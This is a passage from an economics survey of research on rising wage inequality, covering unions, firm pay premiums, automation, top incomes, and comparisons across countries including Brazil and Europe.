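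The Wagner Act is evidence that law can build unions, but not that law caused their decline. Western and Rosenfeld report that the biggest cause was job growth outside traditional union strongholds such as manufacturing. They add that employers fought unions harder from the late 1970s and that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law, became less friendly to organisers in the 1980s. Farber and colleagues found that right-to-work laws, which let workers in unionised workplaces avoid paying union fees, had no robust effect on membership, but Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd later found that such laws adopted since 2011 did reduce membership and wages. Automation and trade removed many union jobs, and political choices made it harder to replace them, but no study cleanly separates the two effects.

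### Bargaining power beyond unions

Some economists see the decline of unions as one part of a broader loss of workers' bargaining power. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that American workers have lost much of the share they used to receive of their employers' rents. They estimated the rents going to workers from the extra pay of union members, workers at large firms and workers in high-paying industries. By their estimate, these rents fell from about 12 per cent of the value added of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s.

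The argument that workers lost bargaining power is mainly an explanation of why labour's share of income fell. It explains inequality among workers only if the lost rents had gone mostly to workers in the middle and at the bottom of the pay distribution. Rents are also hard to measure, because higher pay in some industries partly reflects differences between workers. Competition from new technology or imports can reduce rents too, so a fall in rents is not enough to establish that weaker bargaining power caused it.

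Mishel and Bivens use "wage suppression" to mean that the median worker's pay has grown much more slowly than productivity since 1979. In *Identifying the Policy Levers Generating Wage Suppression and Wage Inequality* (2021), they attribute more than half of the difference to three policy choices: tolerating high unemployment, letting employers weaken collective bargaining, and opening trade on terms that hurt workers without degrees.

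Economists usually compute such shares by taking an estimated effect from one study and multiplying it by the size of the change. Suppose the median worker's pay has fallen 40 log points behind productivity over 40 years. If each extra point of unemployment slows median pay growth by 0.2 log points a year, and unemployment averaged one point more than necessary, unemployment accounts for 8 log points, or 20 per cent of the gap. If other studies suggest that union decline lowered the median worker's pay by 6 log points and trade lowered it by 4, the three policies together account for 18 log points, or 45 per cent.

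The sum is right only if the causes do not overlap. If half of the trade effect came from imports closing unionised factories, 2 of those points are counted twice, and the true total is 16 points, or 40 per cent. High unemployment also weakens unions, so those two causes overlap as well. Technology can overlap with all three, as the example of the collapsing union shows, so a large share for policy does not imply a small share for technology. The same problem arises when readers add up results from different studies. For example, Autor and colleagues' share for returns to schooling cannot simply be added to Western and Rosenfeld's share for unions, because the return to schooling also rises when unions stop lifting the pay of less educated workers.

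Unemployment can affect the college premium as well as the median wage. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* notes that employers often ask for degrees when unemployment is high and drop the requirement when workers are scarce. It also points out that the premium fell in the 1940s and the late 1970s, when unions were strong. But the number of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s, so that decade is weak evidence that bargaining power, rather than supply, lowered the premium.

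### Pay gaps among graduates

The decline of unions explains little of the growing inequality among college graduates, which Autor and colleagues found to be important after 2000. Between 1973 and 2016, 5.3 per cent of private-sector graduates belonged to a union, compared with 39.7 per cent in the public sector. Union decline can widen the gap between graduates and other workers by lowering other workers' pay, but it cannot directly explain why some graduates in private firms pulled ahead of the rest.

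The decline of unions also doesn't fit the timing of wage inequality since 2000. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that the log wage gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew by 0.76 points a year from 1979 to 2000 and by 1.00 a year from 2000 to 2019, when few private-sector workers were still in unions. The institute uses these figures against the skill-biased account, because the college premium almost stopped growing in the second period, but they are just as hard to explain by falling union membership.

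Unions may still have restrained pay at the top indirectly. Studies covering the mid-1970s to the early 2000s find that managers earn less in unionised firms, and union leaders used to protest publicly about executive pay. Western and Rosenfeld could not test whether losing that pressure affected the highest earners' pay, because household surveys do not capture their incomes.

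## How much inequality comes from employers and from pay at the very top?

In the canonical model, an accountant earns the same wherever she works, because a firm that paid her less would lose her and a firm that paid her more would waste money. In practice, average pay differs a great deal between firms. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) reports that these differences make up 30 to 50 per cent of the variance of log wages in the United States and continental Europe.

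This need not contradict the model, since a high-paying firm may hire more able people or compensate them for unpleasant work. But evidence suggests that the employer itself matters. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2016), a survey of research, found that when output per worker at a firm rises by 10 per cent, its wages typically rise by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Workers therefore earn more when their firm does well, even if their skills have not changed, and this extra pay looks like a share of the firm's rents. Low-paying firms may be using monopsony power, which seems to have weakened when workers became scarce after 2020.

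### Following people who change jobs

In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a method for separating a firm's effect on wages from the effect of whom it hires. It treats each log wage as the sum of a worker part, which people take with them from job to job, and a firm part, which everyone at the firm receives.

Suppose firm A pays everyone 20 per cent more than firm B. Average pay alone cannot show whether A pays more for the same workers or employs people who would earn more anywhere. But if an engineer moves from A to B and her hourly pay falls from $36 to $30, and a driver moves from B to A and his rises from $20 to $24, both moves imply the same 20 per cent premium. If nobody moves directly between two firms, researchers can compare them through a third firm that has exchanged workers with both.

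Once they have estimated the two parts, they can divide up the variance of log wages:

Var(ln w) = Var(worker part) + Var(firm part) + 2 × Cov(worker part, firm part) + Var(residual)

The covariance measures sorting, the tendency of high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms. The table shows how inequality can rise among two engineers and two drivers whose skills do not change.

| Situation | Pay at firm A | Pay at firm B | Variance of log wages |
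|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer and one driver at each firm, 20% premium at A | $36, $24 | $30, $20 | 0.049 |
| Same workers at each firm, 50% premium at A | $45, $30 | $30, $20 | 0.082 |
| Both engineers at A, both drivers at B, 20% premium at A | $36, $36 | $20, $20 | 0.086 |

Sorting raises inequality only because A pays a premium. If neither firm paid a premium, the four wages would still be $30, $30, $20 and $20 after both engineers moved to one firm and both drivers to the other. Total inequality would be the same, but all of it would now be between the firms, where before none of it was. Economists call this clustering of similar workers segregation. A rise in inequality between firms is therefore not enough to show that firms' pay policies caused it.

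### Germany and the United States

Card, Heining and Kline (2013), in *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality*, used social security records on about 17 million full-time male workers in each of four periods. They separated the part of pay that workers carry from job to job from the premium paid by each workplace. Wages became much more unequal between 1985–91 and 2002–09. About 40 per cent of the rise in variance came from wider differences in the worker part, 25 per cent from wider differences in workplace premiums, and 34 per cent from sorting, as workers who would earn more anywhere increasingly worked at higher-paying workplaces. The correlation between the worker part and the workplace premium rose from 0.03 to 0.25.

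The pay of people who changed jobs shows the same thing more directly. In 1985–91, men who moved from a workplace in the bottom quarter, ranked by co-workers' pay, to one in the top quarter gained about 23 log points. Men who made the same kind of move in 2002–09 gained 47. Those who moved in the opposite direction lost 22 log points in the earlier period and 43 in the later one.

These results also matter for the college premium. Card and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the rise in university graduates' pay, relative to men with apprenticeships, came from a growing gap between the pay premiums at the two groups' workplaces. A minority came from skills that graduates could take to any employer. In a regression like Katz and Murphy's, the whole rise would count as a higher price of skill.

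The decline of collective bargaining may have contributed to rising wage inequality in West Germany. The share of employees covered by collective agreements fell from 83 per cent in 1995 to 63 per cent in 2007, and many workplaces that opened after the mid-1990s stayed outside the industry-wide agreements and paid low wages. The two trends coincided, but Card and colleagues did not establish that one caused the other.

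*Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2019) used US tax records from 1978 to 2013 and found that two-thirds of the rise in the variance of log earnings was between firms and one-third was within them. Unlike in Germany, firms' pay premiums did not become more unequal. The rise between firms came in roughly equal parts from sorting, meaning that high-wage workers increasingly worked at high-wage firms, and segregation, meaning that they increasingly worked with each other.

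This supports the skill-biased account more than the large between-firm share suggests. In a 2018 version of the paper, Song and colleagues attributed 68 per cent of the total rise to the worker part, "potentially due to rising returns to skill". Segregation belongs in that share because it only changes where people with a given worker part are employed. Sorting accounts for most of the remaining third, which does not fit the canonical model because the premiums that high-wage workers increasingly receive should not exist in a competitive market.

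The records contain annual earnings but not hours, so longer hours at some firms could look like higher pay. Song and colleagues found similar results when they excluded people with low earnings, so differences in hours are unlikely to explain the main finding. In the first version of their paper, from 2015, they reported that pay differences within employers were virtually unchanged, but they later revised this.

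Wilmers and Aeppli (2021), in *Consolidated Advantage*, give sorting a larger role. They attribute up to two-thirds of the rise in US wage inequality since 1999 to the growing concentration of high-paid occupations in high-paying workplaces.

### Biases in the method

The method needs many job changes at each firm, and most firms have few. If a firm's premium is estimated from one person who moved there and happened to get a large bonus, the method sets the firm part of pay too high. It also sets the worker part too low for everyone else at the firm, because the two parts have to add up to their actual pay. These errors raise the estimated variance of the firm part and lower its covariance with the worker part, so the method overstates how much firm premiums contribute to inequality and understates how much sorting does.

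This bias can be large. One study of German records, described by Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, found a low or even negative correlation between the worker and firm components of pay when it used 10 per cent of workers, and a clearly positive one when it used all of them. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2020) corrected for the bias in American and European data. After the correction, firm premiums mattered less for inequality, and sorting was always positive and usually strong.

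Card and colleagues did not correct for this bias because they were interested in changes and assumed it was similar in each period. That assumption is reasonable if workers changed jobs about equally often throughout. If workers changed jobs less often over time, the bias would have grown, and some of the apparent widening of premiums would be spurious.

In the model of *A Firm Link* (2024), the share of variance due to the covariance can fall while the correlation between workers' and firms' types rises, so the correlation is a safer measure of sorting. The German correlation rose steeply, so the conclusion that sorting increased in Germany does not depend on the choice of measure.

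A newer and more fundamental objection is that the estimated premium of firm A over firm B depends on all the chains of job moves that connect them, including chains through quite different firms. Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, found that in records from the Veneto region of Italy for 1999 and 2001, an average of 90.3 per cent of the weight in a comparison of two firms fell on chains that passed through at least one firm in another industry. One worker's move from a bank to a hotel and another's from a hotel to an insurer may be poor evidence of what a bank clerk would earn at the insurer.

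If every firm paid the same percentage premium to all its workers, each chain would give the same answer. Huang and colleagues found that the answers differed significantly, and concluded that the estimated premiums do not describe the wage changes of people who move. They also showed that the graphs economists use to check the method, which Card and colleagues partly relied on, can appear to support its assumptions even when those assumptions fail badly.

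The Italian data cover one region and two years, so the errors may be smaller in the German and American studies. The German finding that the gains from moving to a better-paid workplace doubled is also less vulnerable to these errors, because it comes from comparing the same people's pay before and after a move, without relying on the chains. The precise split between premiums and sorting is much less certain.

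### Outsourcing

In their 2016 draft, Song and colleagues tentatively suggested that similar workers increasingly work together because skill-biased change widened pay gaps while outsourcing kept those gaps from appearing inside firms. An engineering company might hire more engineers and contract out its cleaning, catering and security, as well as some high-skilled work such as legal services. Firms did not shrink, but each came to employ a narrower range of occupations.

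Outsourcing can also raise inequality by itself. Suppose a bank pays its cleaners $18 an hour because it shares some of its profits with all staff, and a cleaning contractor pays $15. If the bank outsources the work to the contractor, the cleaners lose $3 an hour although their skills and tasks have not changed. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found in German records that outsourced workers lost earnings, partly because they had moved to lower-paying employers. Kline reports in *Firm Wage Effects* that high-wage firms are especially likely to outsource, so the workers most likely to be moved out are those who earn more than they would at other firms.

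In the United States, the pay premium at large firms shrank more for less educated workers than for highly educated ones between 1987 and 2013. In 1987, people with a high-school education or less earned 35 per cent more at firms with at least 1,000 employees than at firms with fewer than 100. By 2013 they earned only 15 per cent more. For people with at least two years of postgraduate education, the premium fell from 19 to 12 per cent. The price of skill alone cannot easily explain this, since it should be the same at large and small firms. Outsourcing, weaker unions or stronger competition could be the cause, though information technology may have made outsourcing cheaper.

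### Automating jobs that paid rents

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, added rents, or pay above the going rate, to their 2022 task model. Rents can come from bargaining, licensing rules or a firm's wish to motivate staff. Firms save most by automating the jobs with the highest rents, so new machines tend to replace people in those jobs.

Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, so $7 of his wage is rent. If a machine can do the same work for $25, the firm saves $2 an hour by buying it, while the welder moves to a $20 job and loses $7. The economy is $5 an hour poorer. Without the rent, the firm would have paid him $20 and kept him. If the machine cost $18, it would save the firm $9 and leave a net gain of $2, so automating high-rent jobs is not always wasteful.

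For a group of workers who do not compete with other groups for tasks, the model gives

change in log pay = (output growth − share of tasks lost)/λ − (R − 1) × share of tasks lost

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and R is the ratio of rents in the automated jobs to the group's average rent. In an invented example, output grows by 2 per cent, the group loses 10 per cent of its tasks, λ is 0.5 and R is 1.2. The first term lowers the group's pay by 16 log points, as it would in a competitive market. The second term, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call rent dissipation, lowers it by another 2 log points.

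They tested this on American data for 1980–2016. If automation destroys the best-paid jobs open to a group, pay should fall most in the upper part of that group's wage range and little at the bottom, where workers had no rents to lose. They found the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles. Groups more exposed to automation also moved out of jobs that appeared to pay rents, judging by industry and occupation pay gaps, how much people lost when laid off, and how rarely they quit. On average, the lost jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives.

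Automation accounts for 52 per cent of the growth in inequality between groups in these estimates. Lost rents contribute 10 of the 52 points, and reduced demand for the groups' labour contributes the other 42. Automation's savings raised productivity by about 3 per cent over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. This is another answer to Mishel's objection that large-scale automation should have made productivity grow faster.

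The technology and bargaining accounts, usually rivals, here describe parts of one process. A union contract that raises a welder's pay to $27 gives the firm a reason to automate his job, and he then loses more than a nonunion worker would. Monopsony power, often seen as the opposite of union power, also encourages automation, because an employer that must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker has an extra reason to buy a machine.

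Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that rents stay fixed when a machine arrives. If the welder could agree to work for $25, he would keep his job and lose $2 instead of $7, and no output would be wasted. They find that exposed groups left high-rent jobs, which suggests that such bargains were too rare to prevent the losses. Their model also predicts that automation narrows pay differences within the groups it affects. This fits workers without degrees, among whom inequality stopped growing and then fell from the 1990s, but it does not explain the widening gaps among graduates.

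### The top 1 per cent

The college premium does not capture most of the change in pay at the top, because the highest earners' pay rose faster than that of other graduates. Katz says higher returns to schooling and growing inequality among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 per cent, are the two main parts of the increase in American wage inequality since 1980.

Song and colleagues use tax records with no cap on earnings, so their data include top pay that surveys miss. In their 2016 draft, real earnings between 1981 and 2013 rose by 12 log points at the median and 66 in the top 1 per cent, which began at about $316,000 a year in 2013. Most of these high earners had colleagues whose pay had also risen fast. Pay rose clearly faster than that of colleagues only in about the top 0.1 per cent, some 70,000 people. At firms with more than 10,000 employees, the highest-paid person earned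 137 per cent more in 2013 than in 1981, while the median worker earned 7 per cent less.

Thomas Piketty called the rise of the "supermanager" the main reason for growing income inequality. Song and colleagues replied that the top 50 or so earners at large firms are too few to contribute much, even to inequality within those firms. But their measure, the variance of log earnings, gives little weight to a tiny group. If 0.1 per cent of workers saw their pay rise from 20 to 55 times that of a typical worker, and nobody else's pay changed, the variance would rise by about 0.007, or 4 per cent of the 0.19 increase in the United States. Yet the group's share of all pay would rise from about 2 to 5 per cent. Both sides can be right, since Piketty was concerned with shares of income.

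Several theories explain high pay at the top as the outcome of competition for talent. Sherwin Rosen described superstar markets in 1981. When recordings let one singer reach millions of listeners, a slightly better singer can win most of the market, and a small difference in talent becomes a huge difference in income. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in 2008. In their model a slightly better executive is worth more at a bigger company, so the largest companies outbid the others, and pay follows

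pay = constant × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own company)^(1/3)

In Gabaix and Landier's model, if one company grows eightfold and the rest do not, its chief executive's pay doubles. If all large companies grow sixfold, executive pay rises sixfold. The size of large companies and executive pay both grew roughly sixfold in the United States between 1980 and 2003. The differences in talent can be tiny. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent.

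The same history is also hard to explain with the theory. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that American executives' pay hardly grew from the late 1940s to the 1970s, although companies grew a great deal. The theory could still be right if companies then promoted mostly from within and did not compete for each other's managers, but in that case company size alone would not explain the later surge in pay.

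According to the bargaining account, executives influence the boards that set their pay. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in 2001 by examining whether executives were rewarded for luck. Oil company executives earned more when the world oil price rose, which they could not control, and rewards for luck were smaller at companies with a large shareholder on the board. Song and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, was associated with a 3.8 per cent rise in pay for the highest-paid employee of a very large firm, compared with about 0.8 per cent at firms with 100 to 1,000 employees. Stock options and awards made up 48 per cent of the pay of the top five executives at large listed companies in 2014, up from 15 per cent in 1993. Gabaix and Landier also predict higher pay when all companies become more valuable,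 so the link to share prices does not settle the argument. The oil result is harder for them to explain, mainly because better-supervised executives received less for luck.

Tax cuts could have strengthened executives' incentive to bargain for higher pay. Between 1980 and 1988 the top American rate fell from 70 per cent, which leaves 30 cents of an extra dollar, to 28 per cent, which leaves 72 cents. The fall was smaller for wages, which had been taxed at no more than 50 per cent since the early 1970s. In 2014 Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva compared 18 rich countries and found that those that cut top rates most had the largest increases in the top 1 per cent's share of pre-tax income, but did not grow faster. They took this as a sign that lower taxes had encouraged people to bargain for more rather than produce more. The link between tax rates and top incomes is strong, but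 the inference from growth is weaker, because many other things affect a country's growth. Lower rates also encourage business owners to report profits as personal income instead of keeping them inside a company.

Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef found that American finance workers earned about the same as others with similar education until 1990, but 50 per cent more by 2006. Greater risk to their earnings could explain about half of that premium. Pay in finance was also high before 1940 and low in the decades of strict regulation that followed. This pattern points to deregulation as a cause of the recent rise, but deregulated banks also took on more skilled staff and more complex work, so some of the rise may reflect demand for skill.

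Executives, managers and financial professionals made up about 60 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent of American taxpayers in the mid-2000s, according to Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim, and accounted for about 70 per cent of the growth in that group's share of income from 1979 to 2005. This concentration favours explanations specific to corporate management and finance. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh reply that lawyers, athletes and managers of privately owned companies also made large gains, and that private owners have a strong reason not to overpay their managers. Many other top earners own mid-sized businesses such as medical practices and car dealerships. Matthew Smith and colleagues found in 2019 that these firms' profits fell by about three-quarters when an owner retired or died early, so most of this income depended on the owner's own work, skill or contacts.

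## Why did inequality differ between countries using the same technology?

Firms in rich countries bought similar computers at similar times, and Berman and colleagues found that the same manufacturing industries tended to lead the shift towards skilled workers in different countries. Yet in the 1980s wage inequality rose much more in the United States and Britain than in most of continental Europe. Technology alone cannot explain that difference. Defenders of the skill-biased account can answer that the supply of educated workers grew faster in some countries than in others, while critics point to differences in how countries set wages.

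Katz, Loveman and Blanchflower (1995) found in *A Comparison of Changes in the Structure of Wages* that the 90/10 wage gap among American men working full time widened by 19 log points between 1979 and 1989, and that the British gap widened by a similar amount. In Japan it widened by 11 log points between 1976 and 1990. In France it narrowed until 1984 and then widened moderately.

Differences in the supply of graduates and in wage-setting could both explain why inequality differed between these countries. Growth in the supply of graduates slowed in the 1980s in the United States, Britain and Japan, and the college premium rose in all three. France had a high minimum wage, and its government extended union agreements to employers and workers who had not signed them. Katz and colleagues concluded that these rules kept the relative pay of unskilled French workers from falling much. But four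 countries are too few to separate the effects of supply from those of wage-setting.

### Bargaining or the supply of skill?

In *International Differences in Male Wage Inequality* (1994, final version 1996), Blau and Kahn compared the level of wage inequality, not its rise, among men in the United States and nine other industrial countries, mostly in the mid to late 1980s. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile was 58 log points wider in the United States than the average elsewhere, but the gap between the 90th percentile and the median was less than 1 log point wider.

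Inequality was higher in the United States partly because American men differed more from one another in schooling and experience. After removing those differences, the American 50/10 gap was still 33 to 37 log points wider, and the 90/50 gap was about 18 points wider. American employers therefore paid more for skill throughout the distribution, and the difference was largest at the bottom. Most of the surveys did not record weeks worked, so some of the low American earnings may reflect fewer weeks of work. But a separate comparison with Sweden using hourly pay gave similar results.

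Blau and Kahn traced the difference to collective bargaining. At the 10th percentile, an American union member earned 36 log points more than a similar non-member, while the average premium in the other countries was 10. The premium was smaller abroad because union agreements also set pay for many non-members. In 1992 industry-level agreements covered about 90 per cent of workers in Germany and 98 per cent in Austria, so non-members there received much the same rates as members. As this explanation implies, the pay gap between the 50th and 10th percentiles was wider in the United States than abroad by a larger margin among non-members (42 log points, after adjusting for workers' traits) than among members (28).

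They also tested whether supply could explain the difference. They measured each man's skill by the wage predicted from his years of schooling and experience, using the same formula for every country. By this measure, the other countries had more low-skilled men relative to the jobs available for them than the United States did. That should have made low-skilled men's relative pay lower abroad, but it was higher.

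Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem (2004), in *Explaining international differences in male skill wage differentials*, found more support for supply and demand. In a 1998 version of the work, Leuven and colleagues had objected that the single formula treats a year of schooling as equal in every country, and had replaced it with scores from an international literacy test. The pay gaps between the United States and five other countries (Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland) then fitted supply and demand. Across 15 countries, differences in the net supply of skill (supply minus an estimate of demand) explained about a third of the variation in relative wages. The fit was better for low-skilled workers, for whom Blau and Kahn had found that supply predicted pay differences in the wrong direction.

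The objection is strong because test scores can reverse the ranking of countries by skill. In *Wage inequality and cognitive skills*, Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer used numeracy scores from a 2012 survey of adults in 22 countries. They set thresholds that divided the average country's workers into three equal groups, then counted how many people in each country fell into each group. The table shows five of the countries.

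| Country | Low-skilled share of workers | High-skilled share of workers | 90th percentile wage ÷ median | Median wage ÷ 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 25% | 2.40 | 2.01 |
| Sweden | 26% | 42% | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| Germany | 32% | 37% | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Italy | 51% | 18% | 1.99 | 1.72 |
| Japan | 19% | 47% | 2.32 | 1.76 |

The United States and Sweden fit the supply explanation well. Italy has even fewer skilled workers than the United States but smaller wage gaps, which Broecke and colleagues attribute to weaker demand for skill. Japan is harder to explain, because it has the most skilled workers of the 22 countries and a 90/50 gap nearly as wide as the American one. Germany, which had no statutory minimum wage in 2012, had a wider gap than the United States in the lower half of the wage distribution.

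Across all the countries, net supply accounted for 29 per cent of the differences from the United States in the 90/50 gap and none of the differences in the 50/10 gap. When Broecke and colleagues copied Leuven and colleagues' method exactly, net supply explained 19 per cent of the variation in the premium of medium-skilled over low-skilled workers, compared with 58 per cent in the earlier study. The two samples cover different countries, so it is unclear whether the relationship weakened or was never that strong.

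Adding the share of workers covered by collective agreements raised the explained variation in wage inequality from 29 to 81 per cent in the upper half of the wage distribution and from almost nothing to 41 per cent in the lower half. Skill supply still had a statistically significant effect in the upper half. Twenty-one comparisons at a single date cannot establish causation, and countries with wide bargaining coverage tend to have other institutions that compress pay. But it would be hard to explain inequality in the lower half by skill supply alone.

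### Did rigid wages cost jobs?

If European institutions only stopped wages from adjusting, the fall in demand for less educated workers should have appeared in employment instead. In the canonical model, suppose the relative demand for graduates rises by 14 log points and the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is 1.4. If wages adjust freely and everyone stays in work, the college premium rises by 10 log points. If minimum wages and union agreements hold the premium constant, employers cut other workers' jobs or hire more graduates until the ratio of employed graduates to other employed workers is 14 log points higher.

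The economist Paul Krugman called European unemployment and American inequality "two sides of the same coin". Card, Kramarz and Lemieux (1999) tested this view in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment* by comparing groups of workers, sorted by age and education, in the United States, Canada and France. In the 1980s the relative wages of less skilled workers fell most in the United States, somewhat less in Canada and not at all in France. If Krugman's view were right, France should have lost the most low-skilled jobs relative to other jobs, but Card and colleagues found little evidence that it did.

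Katz and colleagues reported substantial job losses among unskilled workers in France, but this does not show that France did worse than North America, where less skilled workers may also have lost ground in employment. Young people may be an exception. The French minimum wage rose from 46 to 53 per cent of median earnings between 1967 and 1987, and youth unemployment was more severe and tended to last longer in France than in other rich countries.

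The theory also implies that unemployment among skilled Europeans should have fallen, because demand for them was rising. *European versus US Unemployment* reports that it rose. The paper attributes almost all of the growth in British unemployment relative to American unemployment since the 1970s to general upward pressure on wages. In five other European countries, shifts in the demand for skill and in relative wages accounted for none of the increase.

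The 2012 survey gives no more support to the idea of a trade-off. Low-skilled Americans were 26 per cent less likely to have a job than high-skilled Americans, exactly the average difference across the countries surveyed. They were 3.6 times as likely to be unemployed, compared with an average of 2.5. These figures cannot show how many jobs wage floors destroyed, because governments may have made up for some of the losses. Blau and Kahn suggested that public employment and training schemes in Europe partly did so.

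In *Cross-Country Inequality Trends*, Acemoglu (2003) also argues that compressed wages need not destroy many jobs, because they encourage firms to invest in technology that makes less skilled workers more productive. Suppose a worker produces $12 an hour and receives half of it. A machine costing $3 an hour would raise his output to $16 and his pay from $6 to $8. The firm's share would rise by only $2, less than the cost of the machine, so it does not buy one. If a wage floor already sets his pay at $10, the firm keeps the whole $4 gain and buys the machine.

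In this theory, Europe's wage-setting makes demand for skill grow more slowly there. Countries with access to the same technology would therefore choose to use it differently, contrary to the premise of the original puzzle. The effects of technology and institutions also become harder to separate, because a country's institutions would affect its demand for skill.

Wage compression did not last everywhere in Europe. Inequality rose steeply in West Germany from the 1990s, as collective agreements covered fewer workers and pay differences between workplaces widened.

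### Brazil, where inequality fell

Brazil's wage inequality fell sharply from the mid-1990s, while computers were spreading there too. Three changes could have caused the fall: more people finished school, a boom in commodity exports raised demand for less skilled workers, and the government more than doubled the real minimum wage.

Engbom and Moser (2022), in *Earnings Inequality and the Minimum Wage*, studied Brazilian men aged 18 to 54 in formal jobs, which employers register with the government. Between 1996 and 2018 the real minimum wage rose by 128 per cent, and the standard deviation of log earnings fell from 0.86 to 0.67. The 50/10 gap shrank by almost 40 per cent and the 90/50 gap by about 15 per cent. Comparing states, much as Lee had done for the United States, they found that the minimum wage compressed pay through most of the distribution. Because employers report the earnings,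 workers' mistakes about their own pay cannot create spurious spillovers, a problem in the American research.

To explain the spillovers, Engbom and Moser built a model in which firms compete for workers. A shop that pays slightly above the minimum to attract staff from the café next door has to raise its pay when the café does, or lose that advantage. The least productive firms hire fewer people, but more productive firms find recruiting easier and hire more, so employment barely falls. In the model, the higher minimum wage raises pay by 6 per cent at the median and 2 per cent at the 75th percentile, and accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in the variance of log earnings.

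That figure comes from raising the minimum wage in the model with everything else held at 1996 levels. Haanwinckel (2023), in *Supply, Demand, Institutions, and Firms*, allowed schooling, demand and the minimum wage to change together in 151 local labour markets between 1998 and 2012. The minimum wage and changes in demand were still the main causes of the fall in inequality. But the minimum wage reduced inequality only about half as much as it would have alone, and had almost no effect on workers outside the least productive fifth.

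Differences between the models help to explain this. Engbom and Moser treat workers of different skill as perfect substitutes within a firm. In Haanwinckel's model, workers of different skill do different tasks together, so low-skilled workers who move to better firms can reduce the value of an extra medium-skilled worker there. Workers in his model also look for jobs only in their own area, so they have fewer good firms to move to.

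Haanwinckel's result for schooling is harder to reconcile with the canonical model. Within firms, the larger supply of educated workers lowered their relative pay. But it also encouraged the creation of high-paying firms that rely on skilled staff, and educated workers moved to them. The two effects largely cancelled out, so rising education did little to reduce inequality. The wage data are mixed. Between 1998 and 2012, the lead of workers who had finished secondary school over those who had not fell from 50 to 17 log points, while the lead of degree holders over workers who had finished only secondary school grew from 97 to 104 log points.

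Both studies measure pay in formal jobs only. Many Brazilians work in informal jobs, where employers can ignore the minimum wage. *Minimum Wages, Inequality, and the Informal Sector* (Machado Parente, Brotherhood and Iachan, 2024) argues that the higher minimum wage pushed some work into the informal sector and made pay there more unequal. In the paper's model, this raised overall inequality by 4.1 per cent.

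Whether the minimum wage reduced inequality overall, and not only in formal jobs, depends on how much informal work it created, and the evidence on this conflicts. Engbom and Moser found little effect on informality when they compared states. In their household survey data, the formal share of employment rose from 68 to 76 per cent between 1996 and 2012, so Machado Parente and colleagues' account holds only if that share would have risen further without the minimum wage increase. In the same data, inequality fell mostly within formal work, where the standard deviation of log earnings dropped from 0.81 to 0.62 over those years, compared with a drop from 0.81 to 0.78 in informal work.

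### Falling graduate premiums in Europe

The supply of graduates has also grown quickly in Europe, where the canonical model has done better. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, measured the pay of graduates relative to all other workers in eight countries between 1995 and 2019. Averaged across countries and industries, this premium fell from 54 log points in 2000 to 40 in 2019, or from 72 to about 50 per cent. Meanwhile, graduates rose from just under a quarter of workers to nearly 40 per cent.

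| Country | Average graduate premium, 1995–2005 (log points) | Average graduate premium, 2006–19 (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 70.0 | 45.6 |
| Italy | 60.4 | 38.1 |
| France | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Britain | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Spain | 41.9 | 38.9 |
| Finland | 35.8 | 34.7 |
| Germany | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| United States | 54.4 | 55.6 |

O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the decline in the graduate premium mainly to the larger supply of graduates. Industries that invested more in information technology still tended to have higher premiums, so technology favoured graduates, but not by enough to offset the increase in supply. The decline began before the financial crisis of 2007, so the crisis cannot have started it.

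The Netherlands and Italy account for most of the fall in the average European graduate premium, and Germany's premium did not fall at all. The country figures seem to weight every industry equally, so a change in a small industry such as mining counts as much as one in health care. The premium compares graduates with everyone who has no degree, including people who left school early. The share of workers who left school early fell by half, which made the comparison group better educated and would have narrowed the measured premium even if nobody's pay had changed.

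Britain fits the supply explanation least well. Richard Blundell, David Green and Wenchao Jin estimated the canonical model on British data for 1993–2016 and found that a larger supply of graduates was associated with a slightly higher graduate wage premium, although most of the estimates were statistically insignificant. They proposed that British firms responded to the growing number of graduates by adopting more decentralised structures, which need more graduates. The extra supply would then create some of its own demand, as in Haanwinckel's account of Brazil.

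## Why did the college premium stop rising, and why did wage gaps narrow?

The American college premium has stopped rising, though it has not fallen as the Dutch and Italian premiums have. Katz reassessed the skill-biased account at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August 2025. He estimates that the premium rose until 2015 and has been flat since, and that rising returns to education explain 75 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Like Francis, he finds that the equation he and Goldin published in 2008 overpredicts the premium of the 2020s. On his slides, Katz called the 2000s "a puzzle". He also listed four possible reasons why the equation's error has grown since the pandemic, each with a question mark: remote work among graduates, AI, tight labour markets and inflation.

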